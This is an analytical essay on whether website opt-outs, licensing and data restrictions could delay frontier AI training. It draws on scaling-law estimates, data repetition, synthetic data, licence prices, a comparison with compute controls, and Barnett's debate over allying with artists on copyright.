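Epoch AI reports that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a developer has to wait a little under six months (log 2.1 / log 5 of a year) for the 2.1-fold increase in computing power that the larger run needs.

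| Text lost | Model size needed, 2022 constants | Computing power, 2022 constants | Delay at fivefold growth | Model size needed, re-estimated constants | Computing power, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.14 × | 1.05 × | 10 days | 1.07 × | 0.98 × |
| 25% | 1.6 × | 1.22 × | 6 weeks | 1.27 × | 0.95 × |
| 50% | 4.3 × | 2.1 × | 6 months | 1.9 × | 0.97 × |
| 90% | Impossible | Impossible | No limit | About 3,000 × | About 300 × |

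The first row matches the 8% of tokens that opt-outs removed in the Swiss experiments. In the last row, the data term rises by 0.076, which is more than the entire size term, so even an infinitely large model would do worse than the original. With the 2022 constants, a larger model can no longer make up for the lost text once about 79% of it is gone.

These estimates of delay assume that nothing else improves. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues alongside fivefold growth, each delay shrinks by about a third, and the delay from losing half the text falls from six months to three and a half.

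The constants matter even more. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published chart and found that the 2022 formula fitted them badly. The original researchers had rounded the exponents in print, and their fitting software had stopped too early, which they later confirmed. With the unrounded exponents, losing half the text requires 1.67 times the computing power, a delay of under four months. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit is:

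L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

In this version the data term for the example is only 0.0316, so removing text raises the loss by less. Halving the text requires no extra computing power for training, because the example has 37.5 tokens per parameter, and under these constants about 20 gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power.

A developer that made up for halved training text by using 1.9 times as many parameters would have a model that costs roughly 1.9 times as much to run. Epoch AI expects a model to use about as much computing power answering users over its lifetime as it did in training. On that assumption, halving the text raises the model's total computing use by about 45%. The new model might appear on time, but its developer would have to charge more for it or serve fewer people.

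### What the formula leaves out

The runs used to fit the formula had up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The example has 25 times as many parameters and 30 times as many tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew. Whether the estimated delay is six months or zero therefore depends on extrapolating far beyond the original runs, and the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

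D also counts every token equally, but popular sites and news publishers opt out most often. If the missing half of the text were the better half, the loss would be larger than in the table.

A model could lack knowledge of an entire specialism without any visible change in its loss, L, because L is an average over all text. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on facts found only on withheld pages, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5, a very large increase. L then rises by 0.00005, while removing 8% of training tokens at random raises it by about 0.002.

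### Training on the same text again

The formula also assumes that a model is trained on each token once. A developer short of text can train on the same corpus for several passes, or epochs. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much this helps. One of their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

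They summarise the falling value of repetition in a formula for effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. In the example, a developer that loses half its text can train on the remaining 7.5 trillion tokens twice. D′ is then 14.8 trillion, close to the original 15 trillion. With the 2022 constants, this repetition cuts the delay from six months to about six days.

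Newer measurements are somewhat less generous. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. At the lower value, losing half the text costs the developer in the example about three weeks. They also estimated how many passes it takes before repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

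R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

In the example, which has 37.5 tokens per parameter, that is between six and seven passes. If 90% of the text disappeared, the developer would need ten passes to process as many tokens as before. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula implies that this would cause a delay of about three months. If each repeated token is worth less than half a fresh one, the delay would be nearly nine months or more. Chai and Xiong's main experiments used models of at most 361 million parameters, so neither estimate is very reliable for models a thousand times that size.

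Repetition can also do harm that the effective-data formula can't represent. Past a certain point, a model starts to memorise its corpus, and its predictions on new text get worse. Lovelace and colleagues model this with a penalty proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data. They compared the two formulas for 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of computing power. The predicted optimum was a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes under the older formula, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under theirs. When trained, the larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better).

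Developers can reduce memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues cut the penalty by about 70% by using ten times the usual weight decay, a setting that continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero. Kim and colleagues combined much stronger weight decay with ensembling, which averages the predictions of separately trained models. They estimate that a standard method would need about five times as much text to match the best result this approach could reach. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble kept 83% of the benefit. But they worked mainly with 200 million tokens, 1/75,000 of the number in the example, and extrapolated to larger corpora.

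According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), getting the best results from repeated data can require so many sequential training steps that the run becomes impractical under a deadline. Each step needs the result of the last, so adding chips speeds up the run only to a point. This is one of the few ways scarce text could cause a rich developer delays that money can't remove, although the experiments stopped at 1.5 billion parameters.

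Developers that already repeat their text have less room to compensate for lost data. Suppose the developer in the example was making four passes over 3.75 trillion excellent tokens and lost half of them. It would need eight passes to process the same total, and by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula the delay would be about six weeks instead of six days. Villalobos and colleagues' effective stock already includes the benefit of repetition, so adding the full benefit again would be double counting.

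### Text written by models

A developer can also have a model write new training text. *Rephrased* text restates web pages in another style, and *textbook-style* text explains a subject using what the model learned in training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 models, compared both with ordinary web text. When the corpus was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster, and models trained on textbook-style text alone did notably worse in many subjects.

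The gain from mixing rephrased text with natural text is much larger than the loss from today's refusals, which is discouraging for someone hoping to slow AI. Developers still need human text, because the best mixtures were about 70% natural and a model can't rephrase a page that its developer doesn't have. Bigger models didn't necessarily write better training text than models of about 8 billion parameters, so a developer can produce it fairly cheaply.

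Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, give several reasons for doubt. If each generation of models trains on the output of the last, rare expressions and ideas gradually disappear, a process called model collapse. Outside fields such as mathematics, nobody can check automatically whether generated text is right. Generated text also tends to favor common ways of writing over unusual ones. The first objection is weaker if developers add generated text to their human text instead of replacing it, as the Meta study did, and Villalobos and colleagues also mention mixing as a remedy. Checking remains a problem because a model that never learned a fact may invent one.

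Computer code can also replace some of the prose in training data, and refusals by news sites don't affect its supply. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python programs to a text corpus could double its effective size, even when they tested the models only on natural language.

### Learning from checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts instead of on text written by others. A developer gives the model a mathematics problem or a programming task and has it write many answers. Software compares each answer with the known solution, or runs the program against tests. The training procedure then makes the successful attempts more likely. The developer needs problems and a reliable way to check the answers, but not a written explanation of every solution.

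In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying this method directly to a pretrained model, without any human-written examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

This substitute still requires pretraining. DeepSeek's model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the procedure can't reinforce correct answers if the model never produces any. None of the experiments on opt-outs compared how well the resulting models learn from such tasks, so a small loss in pretraining could conceivably have a larger effect later. The loss could also disappear, because developers can put more computing power into the later stage.

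Epoch AI expects this kind of training to let computing power keep growing even if human data grows much more slowly. The argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, where checks are easy and exact. Villalobos and colleagues think it is much less clear whether the gains carry over to fields where output is hard to verify. But programming matters more to AI research than most of those fields do.

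### Books and private conversations

Robots.txt files don't apply to printed books. Anthropic bought and scanned large numbers of them, and Judge Alsup accepted this practice in the *Bartz* case. A book of 100,000 words contains about 133,000 tokens, so a developer would need nine million such books to replace 8% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, a large but not impossible purchase. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books, which would come to over 5 trillion tokens at the same average length. Whether a company may train on scans it made for another purpose is a separate legal question. Books also contain little about recent events or current software.

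Private messages and social media posts are a much larger source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging services each hold around one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets grow so quickly. They doubt that developers could use it all, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy, the average quality is probably low, and competing companies own the platforms.

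Shen and colleagues propose training on data that stays on people's phones. They expect 33 exabytes (33 billion gigabytes) of it from five years of smartphones, assuming one gigabyte per device. Most of their method doesn't yet exist at the necessary scale.

Chatbot conversations are easier to obtain, since the developer already receives them. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. These conversations are less useful for pretraining than their volume suggests, because the model itself wrote most of the words. The users' questions and corrections are probably more useful, and a website owner's refusal to share data doesn't affect them.

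### Refusals as offers to sell

Many of the publishers that refuse access are waiting for an offer, so AI developers can still get their text by paying for it. Josh London of Reuters told Digiday that access to its content "must be earned", and his colleague Alphonse Hardel said the company's robots.txt file means "if you want this, let's have a conversation". Reuters has licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta.

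A licence may give the developer more than its crawler could collect, such as a complete archive, a direct feed of new articles or text in a cleaner format. The developer has to pay for it and spend a few months negotiating, but it can train on other material in the meantime.

Companies seldom publish their fees, but news organisations have reported some of them:

| Seller and buyer | Reported price |
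|---|---|
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million in five years, partly as credits |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, shared equally by author and publisher |
| *New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

Some of these fees also pay for showing the content in answers, so the price of the right to train on it is probably lower. The fees are still tiny compared with what the buyers spend on computing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested about $52.5 billion in 2024, mostly in servers and data centres, and the Reddit fee is roughly 0.1% of that. Epoch AI expects the computing cluster for a leading model in 2030 to cost about $200 billion.

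Such fees can cause only a short delay. Suppose that licences took 5% of a developer's computing budget, a far higher share than these deals suggest. If its computing power grows fivefold a year, it would make up the missing 5% in about 12 days.

Prices could rise as text becomes scarcer. Villalobos and colleagues note that the leading laboratories have so far spent far more on computing than on data, and expect this to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck. At the book price of $5,000 for 133,000 tokens, one trillion tokens would cost $37.5 billion, and a 15-trillion-token corpus more than $560 billion. No developer would pay this for ordinary web pages, whose owners would presumably accept much less. But a general opt-in law could hurt developers in a way that today's scattered refusals don't, because a company that can easily afford a few archives could still be unable to buy a whole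 corpus at the price of the best text in it.

Paying people to write replacement text isn't a realistic way to avoid high prices. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people, typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

An owner who wants to slow AI has to turn down every offer, and this may still fail if somebody else sells similar text. A developer that wants reliable reporting on world events can choose among several news agencies, so one agency's refusal mostly improves the others' bargaining position. An owner's refusal can deprive a rich developer only if the material has no close equivalent.

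### Where substitutes are weakest

Small languages have the least training data to spare. Muennighoff and colleagues give 100 million tokens as a realistic order of magnitude for the filtered text available in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian from one large web collection. If a newspaper in such a language had published 50,000 articles of 500 words, its archive would contain about 33 million tokens, or a third of that supply. If the newspaper withdrew its archive, a developer could repeat the remaining text in training or translate text from English, but translations wouldn't supply local facts that nobody reported in English.

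Specialist knowledge is also hard to replace. The medical gap in the Swiss experiments is consistent with this, since training on mathematics problems cannot teach a model which side effects doctors observed in a particular group of patients.

Neither weakness is likely to delay a frontier model by much. A company can release a model that is poor at Slovenian or rare diseases and improve it later, and neither skill is essential for building the next model. Withholding would matter more if it covered records of how people do long and difficult work, including their failed attempts and their reasons for changing course. Epoch AI expects demand to grow for specialist data of high economic value. But companies keep most such records in internal systems that public crawlers can't reach, so developers have to buy them, hire people to produce them, or collect them from customers who use AI at work.

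## Data restrictions compared with limits on computing power

Most people who want to slow AI would rather limit chips than text. The standard argument for that choice comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which compares how easily governments could control each input a developer needs. It rates the inputs on four properties: whether outsiders can notice the input being used (detectability), whether its holder can deny it to others (excludability), whether regulators can measure it (quantifiability), and whether few companies supply it (concentrated supply). It rates computing power high on all four and data no higher than medium on any.

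Sastry and colleagues' rating for data covers everything from web pages to private collections of expert work, which differ a great deal. The last two columns below rate them separately, but those ratings are rough judgements, not findings from Sastry and colleagues.

| Property | Computing power | Data in general | Public web text | Scarce expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low to medium |
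| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium to high, until it leaks |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Low | Medium, depending on the field |

### Text and chips on the four properties

A large training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 were in the size class used to train GPT-4. Training data is easy to hide by comparison, since 15 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each fit on three 20-terabyte hard drives. A website's server logs can show that its pages were crawled, but not whether they were used for training.

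Text does worst on excludability, the ability to keep others from using a resource. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another at the same time, whereas a thousand developers can train on the same article at once. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem", because anyone who has downloaded a file can pass it on at almost no cost, even if the original website deletes it. Copyright, contracts and criminal law restrain copying only imperfectly, especially across borders. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

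The difference grows over time. A developer that wants to train a much larger model next year needs more chips, so a government that stopped chip sales today would limit that training run. But the developer already has last year's text and doesn't need anyone's permission to copy it again.

Regulators can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, so they can set a clear limit on computing power. PauseAI would count a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, if it had more than 10¹² parameters, or if its developer expected it to be more capable. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the limit whatever the text contains. Regulators can count tokens too, but the count is a poor measure of their value. Under a limit of 5 trillion tokens, a developer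 could keep its best 5 trillion and train on them three times. Limits on operations also weaken as training methods improve, and PauseAI expects that dangerous models may one day need only consumer hardware.

The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC relies on. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips sold to data centres. Public text, by contrast, comes from millions of websites. Common Crawl and large forums are partial bottlenecks, but a developer that loses access to one can usually collect similar text elsewhere.

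### Scarce data as a point of control

Expert data is easier to control because its owners can keep it private. A company that pays surgeons to grade a model's answers can store the results on its own servers and choose who buys them. Open Future (2025), in a paper on data for open-source AI, notes that access to proprietary, restricted data gives developers an advantage, even though most generative models are built on the whole open web. If so, controlling a few private collections could matter more than controlling many web pages.

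Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue that policymakers have neglected data as a way to govern the most capable models. They accept that data is easy to copy, often hard to withhold and increasingly easy to generate. They therefore propose rules for the companies that supply and use it:

- Developers and data vendors would report their datasets to auditors.
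- Vendors would verify their customers' identities, much as banks do.
- Holders of valuable datasets would protect them better against theft.
- Owners could plant canary tokens, unique strings that shouldn't occur anywhere else, in their text. If a model can complete such a string, it has probably trained on a copy.

Canary tokens would partly solve the detection problem. But a model that doesn't reproduce a canary may still have trained on the data, because the developer might have stripped the token out during cleaning or the model might not have memorised it.

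Hausenloy and colleagues mainly want to monitor advanced models and limit specific dangerous capabilities, rather than slow AI in general. A rule that kept certain laboratory protocols out of training might make a model safer without delaying it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) also recommends a focus on data, arguing that the view of the largest models as the main source of risk is outdated. That argument supports monitoring the data used to train smaller models, but it gives little support to withholding text from the largest ones.

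Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data may undermine the governance of computing power as well as of data. For example, checking the identity of a data vendor's customers achieves little if they can use a model to generate a good substitute for the data.

Website owners seldom hold private datasets, and the vendors that do are in business to sell them, so a government would have to restrict their sales. Nobody has measured how much a frontier developer depends on any one private dataset, so any estimate of the delay this would cause is conjecture.

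### Who bears the cost

A limit on computing power can exempt small developers. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls, and PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ operations would do so. The Swiss experiments on opt-outs used about 9 × 10²⁰ operations per model, less than a ten-thousandth of that limit, and the larger Apertus model used 6.7 × 10²⁴, still below it. Opt-outs have no such threshold, and they reduce the training data only of developers who honor them. Apertus's developers did, and lost about 8% of their English web text.

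Complying with opt-outs leaves developers with less text, but the evidence that it makes their models much worse is weak. Universities and open projects are more exposed than large companies, because many of them start from Common Crawl and can't pay Reddit's reported price of $60 million a year. Large companies have older crawls, their users' conversations and money for licences. A respondent to *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed?* predicted that a licensing rule would favour giant companies and places with little respect for the law. The difference in resources is well documented, but it is conjecture that refusals have already widened the gap between the leading developers and everyone else.

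If data restrictions have slowed AI training, they have mostly slowed the wrong developers. People who fear superintelligence want to delay the companies closest to building it, but those companies can best afford to replace missing text. Weaker competition might reduce the pressure on the leading companies to hurry, but it might also give them more money and more freedom to act as they like. There is no conclusive evidence about which effect would be larger.

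Developers in other countries may ignore the refusals. In a comment on *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Chris Leong worried that copyright restrictions would slow responsible projects in Western countries while less responsible ones elsewhere carried on. Another commenter quoted the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thinks attempts to slow AI are likely to penalise safety-conscious developers disproportionately. Some evidence supports the concern: ByteDance's crawler disobeyed robots.txt in a test, and no Chinese developer has promised to honour the policy token. But one crawler's behaviour is weak evidence about a whole country, and a developer that ignores refusals gains only the benefit of the extra text.

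Chip controls face the same difficulty but can reach further abroad than data restrictions. The United States has restricted exports of chips and the equipment for making them, and a foreign developer can't download a substitute. Copyright law gives American officials no comparable way to stop a foreign developer from copying a web page.

### Barnett's objections and the replies

Barnett published *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* in December 2022, when artists were raising money to lobby for stricter copyright rules on AI. Some of his friends thought people who feared AI should join the artists to gain time. Barnett agreed that a delay could be valuable and sympathized with many of Grace's arguments for it, but he objected to supporting whatever rules the artists wanted merely because they seemed better than nothing.

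#### Other inputs keep advancing

Barnett assumes that AI progress has several inputs, chiefly computing power, data and algorithms. If a rule blocks one, the others continue to improve, so the rule's effect depends on which input it blocks and how.

Lauro Langosco replied that any strong restriction would clearly slow AI capabilities to begin with, and that its effects on safety research were more speculative. The commenter scasper added that rules on image generators could reduce the revenue of companies doing riskier work and set legal precedents for other kinds of AI.

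Both replies are reasonable about strong restrictions, but today's refusals remove so little text that more computing power could make up the loss within days, which supports Barnett. If nearly all text became unavailable, more computing power might not compensate, and his premise would no longer be enough to dismiss the delay.

#### A later release could cause a jump

If a law withheld text for several years while chips and algorithms improved, and a court then struck the law down, developers would get the text back all at once. They could then progress abruptly, leaving society less time to adapt. Critics of slowdowns call this accumulated potential an overhang. Barnett thought an overhang was highly likely to increase the total risk, although he said this wasn't his main reason for caution.

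The size of the jump depends on the length of the earlier delay. If missing text put a developer three months behind, getting it back could restore about three months of progress. The jump could be larger if the developer had responded to the scarcity by inventing methods that learn more from each token, since it could then apply them to the returned text. With today's refusals, the jump would probably be too small to notice. A long ban on large training runs could produce a much bigger one, because manufacturers might keep making chips while the ban lasted. Data restrictions therefore carry less risk of a large jump than limits on computing power, mainly because they slow AI development less.

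Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, showed why the level of a restriction matters as well as its removal. Her model can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that building an AI able to transform the world takes:

- 10 units of resources with the best possible algorithms and no attempt at safety;
- 15 units with those algorithms and adequate safety;
- 40 units with today's cruder methods, which she expects would produce an unsafe system.

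A limit of 20 rules out the crude method but permits the safe one. A limit of 12 rules out the safe system but permits an unsafe one. A limit of 5 prevents all three and provides more time, but if regulators later raise it gradually, only the unsafe system will be possible while the limit is between 10 and 15. Kosoy guessed that most restrictions on data and computing power might be beneficial, but she called her overall conclusion uncertain. Nobody knows the real numbers, so legislators can't use her model to decide where to set a limit.

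#### Restrictions change the kind of AI

Barnett's main objection is that limits affect which kinds of AI developers build, and some kinds are easier to align with people's intentions. He therefore wanted rules designed to favour the safer kinds, which a copyright rule would do only by coincidence.

A respondent to the licensing question worried that restrictions on text could push developers towards agents trained entirely by reinforcement learning, which need much less copyrighted material. These agents seemed to the respondent less benign than models that learn by predicting human text.

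Reinforcement learning from scratch was arguably far behind training on text and wouldn't have caught up soon. Developers such as DeepSeek have since combined the two methods. DeepSeek had plenty of text, so data restrictions can't have been the main reason for the shift. Restrictions could still contribute to the shift, because scarcer text makes training on tasks with checkable answers more attractive.

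#### Poor rules may be hard to replace

Barnett argued that if legislators pass a badly designed law now, they may struggle to replace it with a better one later. Europe's data-mining exception, which predates ChatGPT, is a partial example. Voluntary refusals carry much less of this risk because a website owner can remove a line from robots.txt in a minute.

The commenter Dzoldzaya answered that people worried about AI can't choose the rules. At best they will negotiate with groups that have other interests, and will have to compromise. Dzoldzaya thought it foolish to expect nearly optimal rules at the first attempt, and proposed supporting anything better than nothing after accounting for the risk of lock-in. David Manheim criticised both camps for vagueness, because "block progress" in data or computing power isn't a policy anybody can assess. Barnett conceded that he had been somewhat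 vague, and gave the example that he would not fund the artists' lobbying group.

#### Safety research might lose useful data

Barnett imagined a law under which companies could train only on very permissively licensed text, such as works in the public domain. The resulting model might talk like somebody from more than 95 years ago. More seriously, a laboratory might lose access to data it needed for alignment research. Quintin Pope agreed, arguing that models acquire human values mainly by imitating human writing, so a smaller range of writers would make the imitation less reliable and deny many people any influence on those values.

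The commenter Jsevillamol replied that data useful for alignment, such as scores and direct feedback on a model's answers, is unlikely to be public, so stricter copyright wouldn't affect it much. The feedback OpenAI bought for InstructGPT is an example. Langosco granted that a ban on collecting users' data for this purpose could be harmful, but didn't expect the artists' proposals to include one. Another commenter, c.trout, said the artists wanted consent or payment, not an absolute ban, and that nobody was asking to exclude all ordinary web text.

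Barnett's image of a model stuck in the past now looks exaggerated. The openly licensed Common Pile, for instance, includes research papers and computer code. Pope's concern about lost variety is harder to dismiss, because the opt-out experiments compared models' knowledge and language skills, not the values they pick up. Neither objection matters to somebody who believes that no research can make superintelligence safe, because there would be no successful alignment work to protect.

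Jsevillamol also raised the possibility that opt-in rules could backfire by making good training data easier to buy. If developers had to pay for data, more companies might find it profitable to assemble large, well-organised datasets.

### What a binding measure would need

To hold back a frontier developer, a data restriction would have to make opt-in the default and apply to training as well as copying. If it covered only new copies, developers could keep using the data they already had.

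Regulators would then need to know what each developer trained on. The European Union's public summaries list only the largest sources, so regulators can't use them to check individual works. The mandatory reports to auditors that Hausenloy and colleagues propose could give more detail without publishing trade secrets. If data vendors also had to report, auditors could compare vendors' reported sales with developers' reported purchases.

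Auditors would find it easier to examine a declared dataset than to confirm that no undeclared one was used. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss proof of training data, in which a developer shows that it trained the model on the dataset it declared. The developer might, for example, save copies of the model during training and let an auditor repeat selected parts of the training to see whether the results match.

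Records of chip use would also help an auditor check what a developer says it trained on. If a developer declares a model with 400 billion parameters and one pass over 7.5 trillion tokens, the training should take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If its chips performed twice as many, the auditor has reason to ask what else the developer trained on. The check isn't conclusive, because a second pass over the same text would also explain the difference. Still, a serious data rule would probably need much of the same monitoring as a limit on computing power, and so would lose one of its apparent advantages over such a limit.

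To slow AI training, penalties would have to do more than compensate owners, because a rich developer can treat a fine as the price of the text. The power to take a model off the market or require its developer to retrain it matters more. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model, though it can't enforce owners' refusals in countries where the developer doesn't sell.

International reach would be the hardest requirement to meet. PauseAI wants every UN member to sign a treaty and set up an agency to approve large training runs, similar to the agency that inspects nuclear sites. A treaty on data would be much easier to evade than one on computing power. A developer could send a 60-terabyte corpus to a country outside the treaty in about 13 hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. To evade a limit on computing power, it would have to move or buy thousands of chips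 and find electricity for them.

Support inside AI companies has grown for international measures, but not for measures on data. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask for a slowdown now. thezvi reproduces the letter's text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

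The letter mentions neither training data nor computing power. It names no particular tool, and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, so the omission doesn't mean that the signatories reject data measures. Several explained their reasons separately, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wanted more transparency about frontier training, which could include its data, followed by verifiable international coordination.

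Barnett allowed an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away. In that case, he wrote, it would be desperate but sensible to help vaguely friendly groups pass poorly designed rules. Those five years end in December 2027, and the employees who signed the letter say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. On that timetable, his exception might apply. But he preferred to openly ask for regulation on the grounds that AI is dangerous, and the employees have now done so without relying on a copyright dispute.
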